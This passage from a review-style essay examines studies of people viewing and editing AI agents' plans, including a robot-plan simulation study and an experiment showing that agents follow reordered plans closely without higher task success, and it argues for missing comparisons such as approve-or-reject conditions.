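Extra trust is less clearly a benefit. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues see it as a strength of the design that participation builds trust. But nearly half of the requirements went unmet with either version, so people had good reason to keep checking.

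The studies of Cocoa and AMBIPOM also found better ratings. But AMBIPOM's advanced edits didn't produce more correct answers, even though the graders in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* accepted distances and chapter counts within 10% of the reference answer.

### Recent experiments

A robotics study, *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to separating the effect of editing a plan from the effect of seeing one. In its interface, a person describes a kitchen task, such as clearing a table, and GPT-5.1 turns it into a plan for two robot arms. The plan consists of actions such as "pick" and "pour", each with its own settings. Users can reorder or add actions, change the settings or ask for changes in words, then watch the new plan in a physics simulation before the real robot moves.

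Thirty-five people each did one task with three versions of the interface. The full version had every feature, the second showed the main actions but didn't allow editing, and the third showed no plan. People felt more in control with the full version than with no plan, and found the robot's behaviour more transparent.

Perceived control is again the main result, so the study is better evidence about people's experience than about how well the robot did the task. The view-only version also removed the option to step through the plan one action at a time, so any preference for the full version might come from the editing or from the closer view of each action.

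Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues couldn't see what the agent would do with their edits. The simulation addresses this problem, so a person who moves a bowl to the edge of a bin, for example, can see whether it falls in.

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested how newer models respond to a changed plan, without a human editor. The study used pairs of plans that differed only in what the agent should look up first, such as a hotel's ratings or its prices, and ran them on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and, in later tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

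Changing the plan had a strong effect on what the agents did. In the retail customer-service tasks, Luna looked up item A in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. With no plan, it looked up A in 84.9% of runs. The A-first plan raised the rate by only six percentage points because it matched what Luna usually did anyway. Comparing only that plan with no plan could wrongly suggest that the agent barely used its plan.

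Researchers can make the same mistake when they study users' edits. If a Leeds user changes "find three rooms" to "find three rooms, starting with the cheapest", and the agent would have started there anyway, the edit has no visible effect, even though a change to "starting with the nearest" might have a large one.

An agent's default can also be arbitrary. Among runs without a plan, the share in which the agent chose A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points when Li and colleagues reversed the order of a customer's records. A user who cares which record the agent opens first should therefore say so in the plan.

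But redirecting the agent didn't reliably make it more successful. Li and colleagues ran 40 complete tasks with each of the two plans and with no plan, three times on each of three models, for 1,080 runs in total. Success with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than with no plan, depending on the model, the type of task and the plan. For the retail and airline tasks, every difference could have been due to chance.

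This null result applies to a narrow kind of edit. Both plans in each pair were acceptable ways to do the task, so neither corrected a mistake or added anything the agent didn't know. The result does show that an agent can follow an edit closely without doing the task any better.

### Missing comparisons

Most of these studies compare several new features at once with a plain chat interface or an agent working alone. PISTA lets users change a step, but it also gives them explanations, pauses, suggested questions and branches, so the higher ratings can't be credited to editing alone. A fairer test would give everyone the same plan and vary only whether each group could read it, approve or reject it, or edit it.

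None of these experiments has a group that could only approve or reject the plan. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who couldn't edit the plan couldn't reject it either. An approve-or-reject group is especially important because approval is the easiest control to build and use. If rejecting a bad plan and letting the agent try again works as well as correcting it by hand, a plan editor adds little except for users who know exactly what they want changed.

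Another missing comparison is with clarifying questions, which drew out most of the users' requirements in the Excel study by Kumar and colleagues. To find out what the plan adds, researchers would need to compare an agent that only asks questions with one that also shows an editable plan.

The choice of tasks matters even more. In the experiments that scored people's results, the researchers set the goal and decided in advance what counted as correct. This makes scoring possible, but the experiments then mostly measure whether people can find the agent's mistakes. They leave out much of what users do with plans in practice, such as adding personal preferences, as people did in Magentic-UI's user study.

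Suppose researchers tested an agent on the Leeds meeting and scored it by whether it booked a room for 12 people on 14 May. The cheapest room and the one nearest the station would both pass, so an edit that switched from one to the other would not change the score, even though it could determine whether two of the guests can get there. To detect that kind of benefit, researchers would have to let people bring their own tasks and ask them, preferably some days later, whether the result was what they needed.
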